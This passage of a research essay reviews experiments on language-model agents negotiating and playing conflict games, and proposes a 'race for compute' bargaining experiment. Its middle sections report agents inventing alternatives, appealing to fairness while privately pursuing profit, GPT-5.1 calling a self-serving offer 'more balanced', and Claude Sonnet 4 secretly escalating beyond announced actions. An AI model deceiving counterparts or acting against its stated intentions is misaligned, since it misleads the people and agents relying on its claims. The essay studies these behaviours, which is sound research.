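Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, came closer to varying strength. Four small OpenAI models each bargained with copies of themselves over the price of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. In six scenarios, the prompts made one or both sides strong or weak by changing their alternatives and time pressure. For example, a strong seller had many interested buyers and no need to hurry, while a weak one was desperate to sell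 during a recession. The prompts printed in the paper give each side information only about its own position.

The table gives the median price, in thousands of dollars, for four of these scenarios when the agents also had details about the house.

| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
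| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

Strong sellers should get higher prices than weak ones, and strong buyers should pay less. Only GPT-4.1-mini's buyers fit this pattern. With o4-mini, strong sellers get lower prices than weak ones, and strong buyers pay more.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the models ignore leverage, but the prompts may partly explain this result. The prompts kept the seller's minimum at $225,000 and the buyer's maximum at $235,000 however strong or weak each side was. An agent that took these figures as its no-deal value would see no change in the bargaining range. The buyer prompts printed in the paper also set a target price of $225,000, so buyers that opened there may have been following instructions. A better test would change what an agent gets if the talks fail.

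### What agents do with the other side's preferences

In other experiments, researchers told agents what the other side wanted or could afford. This information, like information about B's costs, should be easier to use than information about B's strength.

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. In one game, a seller with a private cost bargained over a price with a buyer who had a private value. Agents given *coarse* information learned only whether some price would benefit both, while those given *full* information learned the exact cost and value.

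Full information sometimes led to more deals but less equal ones. When GPT-5.1 bargained with a copy of itself for up to four messages, full information raised its agreement rate from 70% to 93.3%. Erdogan and colleagues score the balance of a deal as 4s(1 − s), where s is one side's share of the gain, so an equal split scores 1. GPT-5.1's average score fell from 0.84, the score of a 70–30 split, to 0.24, the score of roughly a 94–6 split. Grok 4.7 showed the same pattern with six messages, but not every model did. With six messages, full information improved a combined score for agreement and balance in seven of the ten models.

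The agent that moved first often gained most. With two messages, one agent names a price and the other accepts or refuses. Under full information, a GPT-5.1 seller took 97.3% of the gain when it named the price and 0.4% when it responded, almost exactly as theory predicts for a take-it-or-leave-it offer. With six messages, the seller took 74.5% when it moved first and 32.6% when it moved second.

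Erdogan and colleagues describe this as a first-mover advantage, but in their game the agent that starts also makes the last possible offer. Delay carried no penalty, so if both agents were purely self-interested, the one with the last offer should get nearly all of the gain, however many messages they could exchange. Several models instead divided the gain more evenly when they could exchange more messages. Some GPT-5.1 agents did seem to take advantage of the last offer. Under full information, 56.7% of GPT-5.1's six-message negotiations reached that offer, and in 76.5% of those the agent asked for a larger share than in its previous proposal.

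Another of the games had three buyers and three sellers, who each named one price without seeing the others' prices. Full information reduced the gains of Claude Opus 5.5 agents from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum, and those of Grok 4.7 agents from 97.4% to 62.1%. Sellers who knew how much the buyers could pay asked for more, and buyers who knew the sellers' costs offered less, and as a result many profitable trades failed. These agents knew each other's values, but their demands were incompatible, which can also happen to two developers that agree on p.

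In a game where agents exchanged resources, giving a mediator full information led to nearly the best possible outcomes, but agents that negotiated directly did better with coarse information.

Agents may also understand the other side without gaining from it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. Some agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. In the table, 0 means an agent did no better than walking away and 1 means it got everything it wanted.

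| Who had the list | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Only the buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Only the seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained. The seller's loss of 0.044 is less certain, because a difference that size could plausibly arise by chance with 100 negotiations in each condition. The increase in failed deals is also uncertain, because in a second set of 100 negotiations with no lists and apparently the same set-up, 5% ended without a deal instead of 13%.

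The agents understood the lists and, in their written reasoning, identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. But they often gave up something the other side wanted without asking for anything in return. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues then made the agents name something to give and something to ask for before each offer, but this didn't make the deals more efficient.

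So in the race for compute, checking whether an agent reads a test result correctly isn't enough. A could correctly conclude that B is 80% likely to be strong and still demand 0.8 because that was the first number it saw.

Even agents that can find the best joint plan may not reach it together. In Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, two agents bought resources from a shared supply, and neither earned anything if their combined requests exceeded it. Each model could find the best plan on its own when it had all the information. When the agents' goals conflicted, pairs that couldn't talk earned only 18.0% of the possible total. Talking raised this to 63.2%, but the agents still requested too much in about a quarter of rounds.

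The agents also tended to choose equal splits when another division would have earned them more in total. In the race for compute, a strong A would do worse by accepting an equal split than by racing.

### What an agent's claims are worth

In the house sale, some agents claimed to have alternatives that they didn't have. Shah and colleagues found that o4-mini did this 7% of the time, GPT-4.1-nano 5% and human negotiators 3%. The differences are small and depend on labels that another language model assigned and human annotators only partly agreed with. Several models also revealed their minimum price early when acting as sellers, despite instructions to keep it private.

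Such a low rate of lying seems to make an agent's claims useful. Suppose a strong B always says that it is strong and a weak B says so 7% of the time. The claim then multiplies A's odds that B is strong by about 14, which raises the probability from 50% to 93%. A would make the safe demand of 0.5 to any B that claimed to be strong.

But a weak B would then gain 0.3 of the compute by lying, so its developer would have a good reason to tell its agent to lie. Once more than two-thirds of weak Bs made the claim, A would do better to ignore it. The 7% comes from agents that nobody had instructed to exploit a trusting opponent, so it is a poor guide to what agents would say when a lie could gain them 0.3 of the compute.

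Liang and Xu used a language model to compare agents' private reasoning with what they said to the other side. They found that some agents appealed to fairness in public while reasoning about their own profit in private. Among Google's models, sellers did this more often than buyers, by 9.3 percentage points, while among Alibaba's, buyers did it more often, by 8.7 points. These differences suggest that A would need to know the other side's model and role to judge how far to trust an appeal to fairness, though such an appeal is not a false claim about strength.

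Agents can sometimes detect each other's false or misleading claims. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, GPT-5.1 described an offer as "more balanced" although the offer raised GPT-5.1's own share from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected, and they reached a more even deal. In another negotiation, Gemini rejected GPT-5.1's claim that no trade could benefit both and found the best one available. Both claims were about the possible deals, which the other agent could examine. An agent can't check a claim about an unpublished model unless B also discloses something verifiable.

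An AI agent's honesty in small matters may not predict its honesty in larger ones. In a simulated nuclear crisis described in Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*, models announced an action each turn and then secretly chose one. At low levels of conflict, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84% of the time. At higher levels, its actions went further than it had announced 60% to 70% of the time.

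### How agents forecast rivals in a conflict

Payne ran 21 of these crises between Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, with each model leading a rival nuclear power. Every turn, each side assessed the situation and forecast what its opponent would do. Both sides then chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The scenarios differed in what was at stake, and 12 of the games had a deadline.

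Claude's forecasts were wrong by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149, on a scale where nuclear threats started at 125, tactical nuclear strikes started at 450 and full nuclear war was 1,000. GPT-5.2 also tended to expect less aggression than it faced.

These averages include some very large errors near deadlines. GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint in the four games without a deadline and lost them all. In the eight games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won six. In one of those eight, it held back for 18 turns, and Gemini cited this restraint when it predicted that GPT-5.2 would launch a conventional attack on the last turn, when it was about to lose. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random accidents turned into full nuclear war. In another game, Gemini wrote that repeated bluffs might be hiding a real strike, but still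 predicted only a threat.

No AI model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. The mildest action any of them took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all actions. In the bargaining model, a weak party should concede whenever the contest would leave it worse off, so never conceding looks like a serious failure to respond to relative strength.

But the result may depend on the game. Every crisis ended with a winner, and a model playing to win has little reason to make concessions. Each model led a nuclear power in scenarios about issues such as the survival of a regime or the credibility of an alliance, and one of the two states had a leader described as risk-tolerant. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from the story's. Each pair of different models played only six of the 21 games. These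 models can refuse every concession in a setting like this, but the games don't show how often they would do so if offered a division of the prize.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game. Two equally strong agents repeatedly chose whether to attack or do nothing. From best to worst, the outcomes for an agent were attacking a peaceful opponent, peace, a mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Any attack ended the game. Across four models, 65% of games ended in an attack when the agents couldn't communicate and 42.5% when they could send public messages.

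Chupilkin attributes the difference to signalling and reciprocity. But almost all the attacks came in the first period, and agents couldn't read each other's messages until the second, so the content of the messages can't have prevented attacks in the first. It seems more likely that agents held back at the start because they expected to be able to talk later.

In 2022, Kramár and co-authors built agents for Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and war, that used simulation to estimate how well they would do without an agreement. The agents could do this because the game's rules and the position of every piece are public. A developer bargaining with a rival would first have to estimate how strong the rival was.

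### An experiment that would test the theory

None of these experiments tests whether an agent changes its demand after receiving evidence about its chance of winning a contest. Chupilkin suggests that later experiments of the same kind study hidden information and shifts in power. The race for compute could serve as such an experiment with few changes.

1. Two agents, A and B, have 100 points to divide. If they don't agree, a random draw gives all 100 to one of them, and each loses 10.
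2. A computer decides whether B is strong or weak and tells only B. A wins the draw 40% of the time against a strong B and 70% of the time against a weak one. Both agents know these figures and the probability q that B is strong.
3. A sees the result of a test whose accuracy it knows. It states how likely it thinks B is to be strong and then makes a single demand, which B accepts or refuses.

The draw keeps strength separate from skill, because negotiating well can't help an agent win it. At first, B could be a simple program that accepts any offer at least as good as the draw, and A would be told this. Otherwise A might ask for less because it expected B to reject unfair offers.

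The table shows what A would demand under four different rules if q is 0.5 and the test is right 80% of the time.

| How A chooses | No test | After a "strong" result | After a "weak" result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the most points on average | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Asks for its average chance of winning | 55 | 46 | 64 |
| Always asks for half | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Ignores the test | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The experimenter would need to record the demands as well as how often the talks fail, because the first two rules produce the same failure rates. Under both, the talks fail half the time without a test and 10% of the time with one, but an agent that asks for a share equal to its average chance of winning earns fewer points.

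Repeating the experiment at q = 0.7 would check a less obvious prediction, that the same test raises the chance of failure from zero to 14%. About 50 games with the test and 50 without would probably be enough to detect a difference that large. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations, so running that many games is feasible.

Asking A for its estimate would show whether it had misread the evidence or had understood it and failed to act on it, as Cosentino and colleagues' agents did. But the question might change A's demand, so the experimenter should ask it in only half the games. The numbers and the story should also vary, because agents may fix on the first figure they see or recognise a textbook problem. Replacing A with a more capable model, while keeping the odds the same, would show whether more capable models respond more accurately to evidence about strength.

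A later version could replace the draw with a real contest, such as a programming task, and replace the test result with each model's earlier scores. The agents would then have to judge how well those scores predict the winner. Several hundred such contests would also provide the scores and results needed to estimate m, though only for that task.
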